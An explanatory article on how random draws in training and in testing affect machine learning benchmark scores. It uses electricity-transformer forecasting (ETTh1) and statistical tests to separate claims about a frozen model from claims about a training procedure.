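# Evaluation Randomness and Training Variance in Benchmark Rankings

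## Where randomness enters a benchmark score

A machine learning benchmark is a shared test made up of a task, a dataset and a rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Researchers rank models by score and often publish the ranking as a leaderboard. Every score depends partly on chance, because training a model uses random numbers and, in many benchmarks, so does testing it. Different random numbers give different scores, so two models with close scores can swap places in the ranking.

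Forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past ones, and it is a useful case because each stage is easy to describe. The example here is a neural network that forecasts ETTh1, a public dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer. The dataset covers 17,420 hours and has seven channels, or recorded quantities, including oil temperature. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) uses ETTh1 to score forecasters under simulated sensor faults, and most of the numbers here come from that paper's settings.

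### From the raw series to a trained model

Benchmark builders first split the series in time order. Windmann and colleagues use the first 60% for training, the next 20% for validation (choosing between candidate models) and the last 20% for the final test, which for ETTh1 is about 145 days. If they assigned hours at random, the model would train on the hours just before and after the ones it later had to forecast. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) gives this leakage as the reason time series, unlike text or images, need a split in temporal order. Windmann and colleagues also avoid leakage from the test data when scaling, by subtracting each channel's average over the training segment and dividing by its spread there.

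Benchmark designers choose the date that separates the test data from earlier data, rather than drawing it at random. *QuitoBench* (2026) uses the same cut, midnight on 28 July 2023, for all of its many series. The usual recommendation is to move the cut forward several times and test after each move, but according to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), tests of large pretrained forecasters typically make one cut per series.

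The model trains on windows, each containing a history and a horizon. Here the history is 96 consecutive hours of all seven channels, and the horizon is the next 96 hours, which the model has to predict from the history. Abdelmalak, Putzke and colleagues (2026) slide the window forward one step at a time in *MixBench-TS*, so neighbouring windows are nearly identical. Windmann and colleagues sample 10,000 training windows at random, which is the first random draw in the pipeline.

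Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. The weights begin at random values. The software shuffles the windows and processes them in small batches (16 at a time for ETTh1). For each batch, it compares the forecasts with the recorded values and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Some networks also switch off a random subset of their units at each step (dropout), and some training recipes randomly alter the examples (data augmentation). Different random choices generally lead to different final weights. Windmann and colleagues stop training when the validation error has not improved for ten passes through the data, or after 200 passes at the latest.

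A network also has hyperparameters, settings that training does not adjust, such as its width or the size of each weight shift. Windmann and colleagues pick up to 40 combinations at random from a prepared grid, train a model with each, and keep the one with the lowest error on uncorrupted validation data. Abdelmalak and colleagues give a search algorithm 20 tries for every model on every dataset. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write such a pipeline as

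model = Opt(S, HOpt(S))

where S is the training and validation data, HOpt is the search that returns a set of hyperparameters, and Opt is the training run that uses them. Both functions have random parts. Opt depends on the initial weights, the batch order, dropout and augmentation, and HOpt depends on which settings the search happens to try. Bouthillier and colleagues count even an exhaustive grid search as a source of variation, because the person who laid out the grid could just as well have spaced it differently.

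Computers generate random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence, so reusing a seed gives the same initial weights and batch order. What a "training seed" covers differs from study to study. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controls both initial weights and data order in one group of experiments and only the initial weights in the rest. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) train each model 100 times with identical hyperparameters, so their seed covers weights and data order but not the hyperparameter search. Windmann and colleagues use one seed for both training and search. Two papers that both report "three seeds" may therefore have varied different sources of randomness.

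Training with the same seed does not always produce the same model. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and may combine the partial sums in a different order each time, which can change results in testing as well as training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists this effect alongside others that come from the deep learning software. Coakley and Gundersen avoid the problem by forcing deterministic execution and checking that one seed gives the same result on different machines.

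### Freezing the weights

Once the search selects a candidate, its weights stop changing and it becomes a frozen model. *Hopformer* (2026), which presents a forecasting network, also keeps the learned preprocessing fixed and does not refit on the validation data. Other pipelines train once more on the combined training and validation data after the search, which Bouthillier and colleagues describe as customary. In that case the freeze comes after this last run, which makes its own random draws.

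The sampled training windows, initial weights, batch order, dropout, augmentation and search candidates all involve random draws made before the model's weights are frozen, and changing any of them can produce a different model. Random draws made after that point affect only the test. The training procedure is everything chosen before the seed (architecture, data, optimiser, search method). Running it with one training seed produces one frozen model. A separate evaluation seed fixes the draws made in testing that model.

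### Testing the frozen model

A test window is a history and a horizon cut from the held-out end of the series. The model receives the history, and the scoring rule compares its forecast with the values that the sensors went on to record. The usual rule is mean squared error (MSE):

MSE = (1 / (H × C)) × Σ (forecast − recorded value)²

Here H is the number of hours in the horizon, C is the number of channels to forecast, and the sum covers every hour of every channel. For ETTh1, each window has 96 × 7 = 672 squared differences. Squaring makes an error of two units count as much as four errors of one unit. Because of the scaling, a forecaster that always predicted the training average would score about 1 if the test months resembled the training months, and a useful forecaster should score lower.

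The ETTh1 test segment holds roughly 3,400 possible windows. Windmann and colleagues draw 10,000 from it at random with replacement, so each window appears about three times on average and some never appear. The repeats still add information because each one is later given a different fault. A benchmark that scores every window once avoids this random draw. Either way, the windows overlap heavily. Two windows that start an hour apart share 95 of their 96 forecast hours, and the whole segment fits only about 36 non-overlapping horizons. *QuitoBench* samples whole series, selecting 1,290 for testing by quota so that the most common and often easiest kinds don't dominate the result.

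A stress test repeats the measurement on damaged inputs. Windmann and colleagues corrupt the history, as a failing sensor would, and keep the recorded future as the target. The model still has to forecast the same true values, so the change in error comes from the fault. Corrupting the future too would change the task.

Their noise fault shows how many draws a single test window can take. The software first draws a severity s between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Suppose it draws 0.7. Severity determines how many channels the fault hits:

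k = 1 + ⌊s × (⌈m / 2⌉ − 1)⌋

where m is the number of channels, ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. With seven channels, ⌈3.5⌉ is 4, 0.7 × 3 is 2.1, and k comes to 3. The software picks three of the seven channels at random. To each of their 96 hourly readings it adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, whose spread is 0.7 on the scaled data, which takes another 288 draws. Other faults need a position. A stuck sensor repeats its last good reading, and at severity 0.7 it does so for 67 of the 96 hours, with a separately drawn starting hour for each affected channel. Severity, channels, position and noise together make up the perturbation draw, and the software makes a fresh one for every combination of window and fault type.

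Some forecasting models produce a probability distribution over possible futures and sample several from it, so the score depends on which samples are drawn. Scores for image generators also depend on sampling. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of how researchers score these generators, distinguishes the random noise in the training loss from the noise used to sample an image. Researchers call both "noise", but the first enters before the model is frozen and the second after.

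A model's score is its average error over all test windows, and the leaderboard ranks models by this score. Designers can add steps between scoring and ranking. *QuitoBench* reports each model's mean rank over the individual series. Abdelmalak and colleagues average the test error over several horizons and three seeds, so each reported result summarises repeated runs.

### Standard deviation, standard error and the bootstrap

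Suppose five runs of a benchmark give one entry the scores 0.42, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.48 (invented numbers). Their mean is 0.45, and the variance measures how far they scatter around it. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0009, 0.0001, 0, 0.0001 and 0.0009, which add up to 0.0020. Dividing by four, one less than the number of scores, gives a variance of 0.0005. Dividing by five would tend to underestimate the variance slightly, because the mean was calculated from the same five scores.

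The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.022. It has the same units as the scores and describes how far a single run's score typically is from the average. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.022 / √5, or 0.010. It describes how far the average of five runs typically is from the average of a very large number of runs. Twenty runs would leave the standard deviation near 0.022 and halve the standard error to 0.005. The standard deviation is the relevant figure for someone who will use one trained model, since more runs do not make the next one more predictable. The standard error is the relevant figure for judging how precisely the runs estimate the average. The square-root rule assumes independent scores, and errors on overlapping test windows are not independent.

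The bootstrap estimates the same kind of uncertainty by resampling the observed data with replacement. A computer draws five scores from the original five, perhaps 0.42, 0.45, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.48, and records their mean, 0.456. It repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the means, from about 0.432 to 0.468, is a 95% percentile bootstrap interval. The interval is rough with five scores, because resampling can only draw values that the runs produced.

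The variation that a bootstrap interval covers depends on what the researcher resamples. Windmann and colleagues compare architectures by resampling the test windows and keeping the trained model fixed. In their study of data sampling, Bouthillier and colleagues resample the training data, retrain on each new sample, and test on the examples left out, so the model varies too. Both groups call their method a bootstrap.

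The same ambiguity applies to the five invented scores. They could come from one frozen model under five evaluation seeds, or from five models trained with different seeds and tested on the same windows. The mean, standard deviation and standard error are the same in both cases. Retesting takes much less compute than retraining. In the default configuration of the sensor-fault benchmark, training took about 624 GPU hours, while testing the selected models took at least 17. A researcher with limited compute may therefore repeat only the test, and call the ranking stable if the same model comes first each time. If a ranking survives new test draws, what can the researcher conclude about the models, and what about the procedures that produced them?

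## Claims about a trained model and claims about a training procedure

A ranking that stays the same across new test draws is good evidence about the trained models it compares, but weak evidence about the procedures that trained them. Each procedure produced only one model, and training with another seed might reverse the order.

### The two claims

Let f be a frozen model, and let e(f, w, p) be its error on test window w under perturbation draw p. Its expected error is

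R(f) = average of e(f, w, p) over w and p

where the average runs over every window and simulated fault that the benchmark could draw. The claim that frozen model f is better than frozen model g is then

R(f) < R(g)

More evaluation seeds give better estimates of R(f) and R(g), and no training seed appears in the formula.

A training procedure yields a different model for each seed, so a claim about it needs one more average. Write A(s) for the model that procedure A produces with training seed s. "A tends to produce better models than B" can mean that A's models have the lower error on average:

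average of R(A(s)) over s < average of R(B(s)) over s

It can also mean that a model from A will beat a model from B more often than not:

probability that R(A(s)) < R(B(s′)) is greater than 1/2

with s and s′ drawn independently. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, define superiority in both ways, and the two definitions can disagree. Suppose four runs of A give errors of 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.60, and four runs of B give 0.43, 0.43, 0.44 and 0.44 (invented numbers). A wins 12 of the 16 possible pairings, but B has the lower average, 0.435 against 0.458, because one of A's runs went badly. Someone who will train many models and use them all should prefer B. Someone who will train one, and can discard an obvious failure and start again, may prefer A.

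Each claim treats the random draws differently:

| Source of variation | Claim about frozen models | Claim about training procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Test windows and perturbation draws | average over | average over |
| Initial weights, batch order, dropout | hold fixed | average over |
| Random choices in the hyperparameter search | hold fixed | average over |
| Training data | hold fixed | hold fixed for a claim about one dataset, average over for a claim about the task in general |

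The last row is often the hardest to satisfy. Bouthillier and colleagues define the expected risk of a whole pipeline as an average over seeds, hyperparameter searches and training sets, with each training set drawn afresh from the same source. This isn't possible for ETTh1, which records the single history of one electrical transformer. Most claims about forecasting procedures therefore hold the training data fixed and apply to a particular architecture and recipe on a particular dataset.

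### Classifiers and learning algorithms

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, separated the two kinds of claim in a taxonomy of nine statistical questions. A classifier is a function that assigns an example to a class, and a learning algorithm is a function that constructs a classifier from labelled examples. Eight of the questions concern a single application, and they vary by whether the subject is a classifier or an algorithm, whether the goal is to measure accuracy or choose between two candidates, and whether data are plentiful or scarce. The ninth is which of two algorithms will do better on new applications, and Dietterich calls it perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning.

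Two products illustrate the difference. A company that sells an instrument for identifying blood cells trains a classifier once and ships it in the instrument, so it wants the most accurate classifier it can find. A company that sells email software with a junk filter ships a learning algorithm, because the filter keeps updating its rules from the messages each user flags. The email company will never see most of the resulting classifiers, so it needs an algorithm that usually produces good ones.

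The questions need different experiments even when data are plentiful. To choose between two classifiers, Dietterich sets aside a test set and applies McNemar's test, which uses only the examples on which exactly one classifier is wrong. Suppose classifier A alone is wrong on 40 examples and classifier B alone on 20. The statistic is

(|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) = 361 / 60 ≈ 6.0

If classifiers A and B were equally accurate, the statistic in McNemar's test would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so if it does exceed 3.84 and B made fewer errors, B is probably the better classifier. To choose between the algorithms that produced A and B, a researcher has to train each algorithm repeatedly. Dietterich describes a design from the DELVE benchmarking project that divides the data into one test set and several separate training sets, then trains both algorithms on every training set.

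Dietterich also applied McNemar's test to algorithms, but warned that it does not measure variation from the choice of training set or from randomness inside the algorithm, such as a neural network's initial weights. Dietterich therefore recommends the test for this purpose only when there is reason to believe that both are small. For an algorithm that is fast enough to run ten times, Dietterich recommends five rounds of splitting the data in half, training on each half and testing on the other. This works for independent examples but not for time series, because random halves would mix past and future.

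Nadeau and Bengio likewise pointed out that most significance tests in the machine learning literature ignore variability from the choice of training set. Neither their warning nor Dietterich's shows how much this matters in practice.

### A network compared with itself

Reimers and Gurevych measured the size of the problem by comparing a training procedure with itself. They call the whole set-up (architecture, optimiser, loss function and so on) a learning approach, and a particular set of weights a model. They took one neural network design for tagging words in text, such as marking the names of people and places, and trained 100,000 copies on each of seven tasks. Only the random numbers differed between copies trained on the same task. They then assigned half of the copies to an imaginary "approach A" and half to an "approach Ã", paired them up, and ran a standard bootstrap significance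 test on each pair's test scores. Because the approaches are identical, a sound way of comparing them should find a difference in about 5% of pairs at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

The study found a statistically significant difference in 10.72% to 34.48% of pairs of trained models, depending on the task. The rate was highest for detecting events in news text. On that task, a gap of about two points in F1 (a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall) was enough for significance, but one pair in twenty differed by more than 4.32 points, and the largest gap was 9.04.

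The significance test worked correctly. Its null hypothesis is that two particular models would do equally well on all data of that kind, and in many of these pairs one network really was better. The mistake is to infer from this that the better network's training approach is better. The rate of false conclusions also depends on how large the differences between retrained networks are, compared with the gap that the test can detect. The largest 5% of gaps started at 1.2 times the significance threshold on the task with the lowest rate, and at 2.2 times on event detection. Enlarging the test set would therefore raise the rate of false conclusions, because the test would then detect smaller real differences between networks from the same procedure.

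Reimers and Gurevych found significant differences in 9.38% to 29.08% of comparisons even when they trained 50 models on each side and tested only the one from each side with the best score on the development set (also called the validation set). Researchers commonly cite this selection step as a defence, because it means they don't compare arbitrary runs. For names in English text, the rate of significant differences stopped falling after about 40 to 50 models, and with 100 it was 21.06%.

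Selecting a model by its development score has so little effect because that score is itself noisy. In an example from the paper, two models from the same approach have true accuracies of 80% and 76%. The development set understates the first by two points and overstates the second by two, so both score 78% and the researcher has no reason to prefer either. On the test set they score 81% and 75%. Whether the approach beats a rival that scores 79% therefore depends on which model the researcher happens to pick. In the experiments, the rank correlation between development and test scores ranged from about zero to 0.42, so a high development score was weak evidence of a high test score.

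The false positives fell to the expected level when Reimers and Gurevych compared groups of models. With 25 runs on each side, a test on the averages found a difference in 4.60% to 5.18% of cases, and a test based on their probability definition gave almost the same rates. Averaging also shrinks the gaps that chance can produce. On event detection, one comparison in twenty showed a gap of more than 4.32 points between single runs, 1.39 between averages of ten runs and 0.97 between averages of twenty. The experiments used one type of network and kept the training, development and test data fixed, so the exact rates are specific to that setting. The same reasoning applies to any training procedure whose retrained models differ in true accuracy.

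The same confusion appears in recent work on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), researchers commonly train a single model and then run the unlearning method on it with three, five or ten different seeds. The results support a claim only about unlearning from that one model, however many unlearning seeds the researchers use.

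### The older debate in forecasting

Economists ran into a similar problem with forecasts. Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, which a journal published in 1995, proposed a test that needs only two series of forecast errors. For each period t, the user takes the difference between the squared errors, d(t) = e_A(t)² − e_B(t)², and then computes

DM = d̄ / √(ω / n)

where d̄ is the average difference over n periods and ω estimates the variance of the differences, allowing for correlation between neighbouring periods. A value far from zero is evidence that one forecaster is more accurate. It makes no difference to the calculation whether the forecasts came from a regression or a panel of experts. In the terms used here, the test concerns the forecasts themselves, and so comes closest to a claim about frozen models.

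Users soon applied the test to forecasts from models with coefficients estimated from past data. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) observe that the test would have had limited success if it had worked only for judgmental forecasts, such as those in surveys, because such data are scarce. Most forecasts came from models, and their estimated coefficients contain errors of their own. *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability* (West, 1996) shows how to test predictive accuracy when the predictions depend on estimated coefficients.

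West's null hypothesis is that two models are equally accurate at their population coefficients, the values the estimates would approach with unlimited data. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, instead compared models at their estimated coefficients. Suppose the quantity to be forecast is pure noise around zero, with variance 1. One model always predicts zero, and a larger model adds a useless predictor, also of variance 1, whose true coefficient is zero. At the population coefficients, the two models make identical forecasts, so they are equally accurate. But with 100 past observations, the estimated coefficient typically misses zero by about 0.1, which adds about 0.01 to the larger model's expected squared error, so the smaller model is the better choice for forecasting next month.

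In their 2003 working paper, Giacomini and White evaluate what they call a forecasting method, which includes the model, the way of estimating its coefficients, and the stretch of past data used for the estimate. This is close to a training procedure. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* shows that their null hypothesis cannot hold when a forecaster keeps re-estimating the coefficients on a moving window of fixed length, which is the scheme their test assumes. This is a problem for the test, but it does not affect the distinction between a model at its ideal coefficients and a method with its estimated coefficients.

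*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2015) objects that people had used the Diebold-Mariano test to compare models when it was meant to compare forecasts. For comparing models, Diebold prefers procedures that use the full sample, finding them simpler and more compelling than holding data back to imitate forecasting. This advice is harder to follow with neural networks, because a network with more weights than data points can fit its training data almost perfectly. Its fit is then a poor guide to its accuracy, so researchers fall back on held-out data. Diebold's warning still applies to them, because a significant difference between two sets of forecasts is a finding about those forecasts and not about the models that produced them.

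Random initialisation adds a problem that does not arise in these papers. Fitting an ordinary regression to the same data always gives the same coefficients, so all of its estimation uncertainty comes from having observed one sample rather than another. Fitting a neural network twice to the same data can give different weights and different forecasts. Giacomini and White condition on the information available when the forecaster makes the prediction. That information determines a regression's coefficients, but it determines a network's weights only once the seed is fixed. A researcher is therefore evaluating a particular trained model if they treat the seed as known, and the training procedure if they treat it as unknown.

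*Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026) forecasts interest rates with a linear model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees built with random choices. The linear model has no random seed, so its ten versions use from one to ten factors. The forest's ten versions differ only in the seed. The study keeps all ten throughout the analysis instead of choosing one, and uses Diebold and Mariano's statistic to compare the forecasts with a simple rule that predicts no change. All the versions are tested on the same 115 months, so the ten forests show the effect of the seed but add no evidence about other months.

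### Four users and the claims they need

Like the blood-cell company, a utility that buys one trained forecaster and runs it unchanged needs a claim about that frozen model. The right experiment is to test the exact checkpoint (the saved weights) on many windows and faults like those it will face. Once the utility has the weights, training variance no longer matters to it. Training variance would matter if the seller had quoted an average over five runs and delivered the model from a sixth, or if the utility planned to train its own copy from the published recipe.

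For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) retrained BERT, a widely used language model, 25 times, changing the initial weights and the order of the training data. On most tasks the original checkpoint scored within the range of the 25 copies, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage. Some of the gap may come from small differences in the training set-up, which the team could not reproduce exactly. Either way, a buyer who expected a retrained BERT to match the published one would have been wrong on those two tasks.

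A paper that proposes a new architecture needs to make a claim about the training procedure, because readers will train the architecture themselves, usually on other data, rather than use the paper's weights. One run each of the new and old architectures can't support that claim, even with a very large test set. Sellam and colleagues distinguish several experimental designs. If the new method is an addition to an existing model, the researcher can apply it to each of the 25 checkpoints and compare each result with the unmodified checkpoint. If the two architectures have nothing in common, the researcher needs separate groups of runs and has to treat their errors as uncorrelated.

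When the baseline is a single published model that nobody is going to retrain, Sellam and colleagues treat it as fixed and count only the uncertainty from the new method's seeds and from the test examples. This gives a mixed claim, that models from the new procedure are on average better than that particular checkpoint. The claim is valid but weaker than saying that the new procedure beats the old one.

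A company that retrains its forecaster every week is in a similar position to the maker of the junk filter. It will use 52 models in a year, and it wants to know how good they will be overall and how much they will vary. Each retraining brings new data and new random draws, and a test of one week's model captures the effect of neither. In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) studied how often to retrain ten kinds of model, five of them neural networks, each trained across thousands of daily or weekly series. Less frequent retraining preserved and often improved vertical stability, which is the agreement between forecasts of the same date made at successive times. An earlier study by Zanotti, *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025), found that retraining less often did not harm accuracy. For this company,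 the retraining schedule is part of the procedure under test. Retraining less often also makes each model matter more, since a poor one stays in use for longer.

The fourth user is reading a table in which a model's deviation across seeds is exactly zero. *Monotone-Constrained Diffusion Models for Long-Horizon Production Forecasting* (Abraha and Lucet, 2026) compares six forecasters on six public datasets, including ETTh1, at four horizons each, and repeats everything with three seeds. Two of the six are Chronos models, which are foundation models that their developers had already trained on large collections of data. Abraha and Lucet used them zero-shot, without further training.

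| Model | Mean MSE over three seeds | Standard deviation | What the seed changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.357 | 0.003 | model retrained |
| iTransformer | 0.362 | 0.001 | model retrained |
| SIMS-TS | 0.474 | 0.016 | model retrained |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.520 | 0.000 | nothing |
| Chronos-2 | 0.526 | 0.000 | nothing |
| CSDI | 0.604 | 0.061 | model retrained |

Abraha and Lucet note that the zeros arise because the Chronos models forecast without random sampling, so three runs of the same weights on the same data give the same numbers. Nobody retrained Chronos, so the zeros give no information about its training procedure, though a reader who skips the note may conclude that Chronos is the most stable method in the table. Its score would probably change if its developers trained it again with another seed, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

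CSDI's standard deviation, 0.061, describes a procedure, although it may describe more than training. CSDI generates forecasts by random sampling, so a new seed may change the sampling as well as the weights. On the first seed CSDI scored 0.519 and came fourth, just ahead of Chronos-Bolt. On the other two it came last, with an average of about 0.65. Someone choosing between downloading Chronos-Bolt and training CSDI can use these figures directly. On these datasets the fixed checkpoint easily beat two of the three CSDI runs and practically tied with the third. But the table contains three outcomes of the CSDI recipe and only one of the Chronos recipe, so it can't show that the Chronos recipe is better.

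The two Chronos models are 0.006 apart, and rerunning the evaluation with a thousand seeds would not change that, because the gap is exact for these checkpoints on these test sets. Reruns can't show whether the gap would persist on other months or datasets, which is a question of test-period error.

### Whether science should care only about procedures

The objection that claims about frozen models have no place in research is right when a paper recommends a method. Other people can reuse the training recipe, but repeating it produces different weights, because the weights depend partly on chance. Sellam and colleagues similarly warn that work on one BERT checkpoint may reveal the quirks of that checkpoint rather than anything about how BERT was designed. The false-positive rates that Reimers and Gurevych found show how badly a single comparison can mislead.

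Requiring several training runs for every claim goes too far, because people use frozen models. Sellam and colleagues estimated that training one copy of BERT uses about 1,728 hours of compute on Google's specialised chips, and most researchers who use BERT download one of a few public checkpoints instead. If a checkpoint that thousands of people use fails when a sensor sticks, that failure matters whether or not a retrained copy would share it. Researchers can establish the failure without training 25 copies, but they need many test windows and a careful choice of faults.

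Explaining the failure requires retraining the model, because no one can tell from a single checkpoint whether the architecture or an unlucky seed caused it. If the architecture is at fault, most retrained copies should fail in the same way, and users should switch to another design. If the seed is at fault, training again with the same recipe and a new seed may be enough to fix it.

Claims about a frozen model also stop applying sooner than claims about a training procedure. When the supplier replaces the checkpoint, the user has to test the new one from the beginning, even if the supplier trained it with the same procedure.

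## What varies when a frozen forecaster is tested again

A utility can run the same benchmark twice on one trained forecaster, without changing its weights, and get two different scores because the benchmark uses random draws. Close scores show that the benchmark uses enough draws to measure how the forecaster does on the months in the test set. Both runs used the same months, so comparing them gives no information about how the score would change in other months.

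### Three layers of evaluation randomness

A score under simulated faults has three sources of randomness, which people often group together as "evaluation noise". Window sampling determines which stretches of the held-out data the model has to forecast. Perturbation draws determine how severe the fault on each window is and where it falls. The third source is the test period, the particular months that happened to come at the end of the recorded series. A researcher can easily redraw the windows and faults but can't redraw the test period.

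When Windmann and colleagues change the evaluation seed, they get a new sample of 10,000 test windows, all with new faults. The trained models, the dates that separate training from test data, the list of fault types and the range of severities stay the same. Windmann and colleagues state that this check does not cover variation from the data split.

How much randomness a perturbation draw contains depends on the fault. Drift adds a constant offset to the affected channels, so only the severity and the choice of channels vary, whereas noise requires hourly draws. A spike also needs a random time step for each affected channel. Missing data affects all channels at once, so the choice of channels doesn't vary. The variation measured across draws of one fault type is therefore a poor guide to the variation for another.

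### Why more draws remove only part of the error

Let e₁, e₂, …, e_K be the errors of a frozen model on K windows. The software draws each window at random, with replacement, from the test period and gives it its own random fault. The score is the average of the K errors. Because the draws are independent, the variance of their sum is K times the variance σ² of a single draw. Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K²:

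variance of the score = (K × σ²) / K² = σ² / K

The variance of a single draw has two parts:

σ² = V_window + V_fault

Each window has an average error over all the faults it could receive, and V_window is the variance of these averages from window to window. V_fault is the variance of the error across faults within a window, averaged over all windows. There is no cross term, because deviations from a window's own average have mean zero within that window. Both parts shrink as 1/K.

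Suppose, using invented numbers, that the standard deviation is 0.30 between windows and 0.20 between faults on the same window. Then σ² is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, and the standard error is 0.036 with 100 draws and 0.0036 with 10,000.

With unlimited draws, the score settles on the model's average error over this test period. Another period of the same length would have a different average. The variance between such averages, V_period, does not depend on K:

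variance of the score over draws and periods = V_period + (V_window + V_fault) / K

The term divided by K is the Monte Carlo error, and V_period is the test-period error.

Some ways of reducing Monte Carlo error take less compute than adding draws. Scoring every window equally often removes V_window. Windmann and colleagues point out that severities could come from a fixed grid instead of random draws, which would remove the part of V_fault that comes from severity. They also measure clean error and error under each fault on the same sample of windows. A sample with many hard windows tends to raise both errors, so much of this sampling variation cancels when they divide one by the other to get a fault's degradation.

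Monte Carlo error also biases worst-scenario degradation upwards, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. Suppose two faults have the same true degradation, 1.300, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.010. The larger estimate will average about 1.306. The bias shrinks as K grows, but the maximum over a benchmark's eight fault types will still be slightly too high on average at any finite K.

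### What 10,000 windows cover on ETTh1

The last fifth of ETTh1's 17,420 hours makes a test segment of 3,484 hours. A window takes up 192 hours with its history and horizon, so there are 3,484 − 192 + 1 = 3,293 possible starting points. (If the earliest histories may reach back into the validation data, there are 3,389.) With 10,000 draws, the chance that a particular window never appears is

(1 − 1/3,293)^10,000 ≈ 0.048

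so the sample misses about 160 windows.

This design is inefficient for measuring clean error. Scoring each of the 3,293 windows once would take a third of the computation and give the exact average for the test segment, with no Monte Carlo error. The repeated draws are useful only for measuring error under faults.

In the example above, a sample of 10,000 is therefore large enough to estimate one model's average error over these 145 days, under these simulated faults, to within a few thousandths. It can show whether one checkpoint beats another on this segment if their average errors differ by more than that.

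The ETTh1 test segment cannot show how either checkpoint would do at other times. The whole series is just under two years long, so the test segment covers less than five months and misses more than half of the calendar year. If a model forecasts badly in one of the missing months, even ten million draws will not reveal it. The segment fits only 18 complete, non-overlapping windows, counting their history.

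### How overlap changes the standard error

The 10,000 draws are independent even though the windows overlap, because the software picks each window without regard to the others. The σ²/K formula is therefore correct for Monte Carlo error. The overlap matters when someone uses the pool of windows to judge how the model would perform in another period, because neighbouring windows add very little new evidence.

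The variance of an average of n correlated errors is

variance of the mean = (V / n) × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − h/n) × ρ(h)]

Here V is the variance of one window's error, ρ(h) is the correlation between the errors of windows that start h hours apart, and the sum runs over h from 1 to n − 1. The formula assumes V and ρ(h) stay the same throughout the period. If every ρ(h) is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to V/n. If the correlations are positive, the bracket exceeds 1, and dividing n by it gives an effective number of independent windows.

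A simple model gives a rough size for the bracket on ETTh1. It assumes that errors in different hours are independent and that the forecast for a given hour hardly changes as the window slides forward. Windows that start h hours apart share 96 − h of their 96 forecast hours, so the correlation between their errors is 1 − h/96, which reaches zero at 96 hours. With n = 3,293, the bracket comes to about 95, and the effective number of windows is 3,293 / 95, or about 35, which is close to the 36 non-overlapping horizons.

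Correlations between real errors can be higher or lower than this model assumes. A cold spell can make several days in a row hard to forecast, which raises the correlations and lowers the effective number. Forecasts of the same hour from different starting points also differ, which lowers the correlations and raises the effective number.

The standard deviation between windows is 0.30. If all 3,293 windows were independent, the standard error would be 0.30 / √3,293 = 0.005. With 35 effective windows, it is 0.30 / √35 = 0.051, about ten times larger. The table combines this error with the Monte Carlo error from the earlier example by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

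| Windows drawn (K) | Monte Carlo error | Test-period error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

In this example, increasing the number of draws beyond K = 1,000 brings little further benefit. The test-period error is usually smaller for the difference between two models' scores than for either score, because weeks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

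### The moving-block bootstrap

Researchers can use a moving-block bootstrap to estimate test-period error without calculating each correlation. It resamples runs of consecutive windows, which preserves the dependence within each run. An ordinary bootstrap loses this dependence because it resamples single windows and breaks up the runs of good and bad weeks.

*Hopformer* uses this method to compare forecasters. One of its datasets contains hourly electricity prices for five markets. Every model forecasts the next 24 hours from each of 366 forecast origins (the times at which it issues a forecast), spaced one day apart. For each origin, the paper takes the difference between two models' errors, averaged over markets and three seeds. It then picks random blocks of seven consecutive origins, and blocks that run past the end of the year continue from its beginning. It joins 53 blocks, cuts the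 result to 366 origins and records the mean difference. It repeats this 10,000 times to get a 95% interval.

Blocks need to be long enough to contain the dependence, but longer blocks leave fewer to resample. The team requires each block to span at least as many origins as one forecast horizon overlaps. It also tests three block lengths and counts a difference as stable only if it is significant at all three. On electricity prices, Hopformer's improvement over a network called TSMixerX was significant with seven-day blocks (p = 0.0495 after adjusting for the number of comparisons), but the adjusted p-value rose to 0.48 at the least favourable of the three lengths.

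A test period can be too short for the check. One retail dataset has 46 weekly origins and a horizon of 48 days, so each forecast overlaps the next six. The team's longest block there is 12 origins, and its rule requires at least four times that many, or 48. The dataset has only 46, so the team claims no stable result on it.

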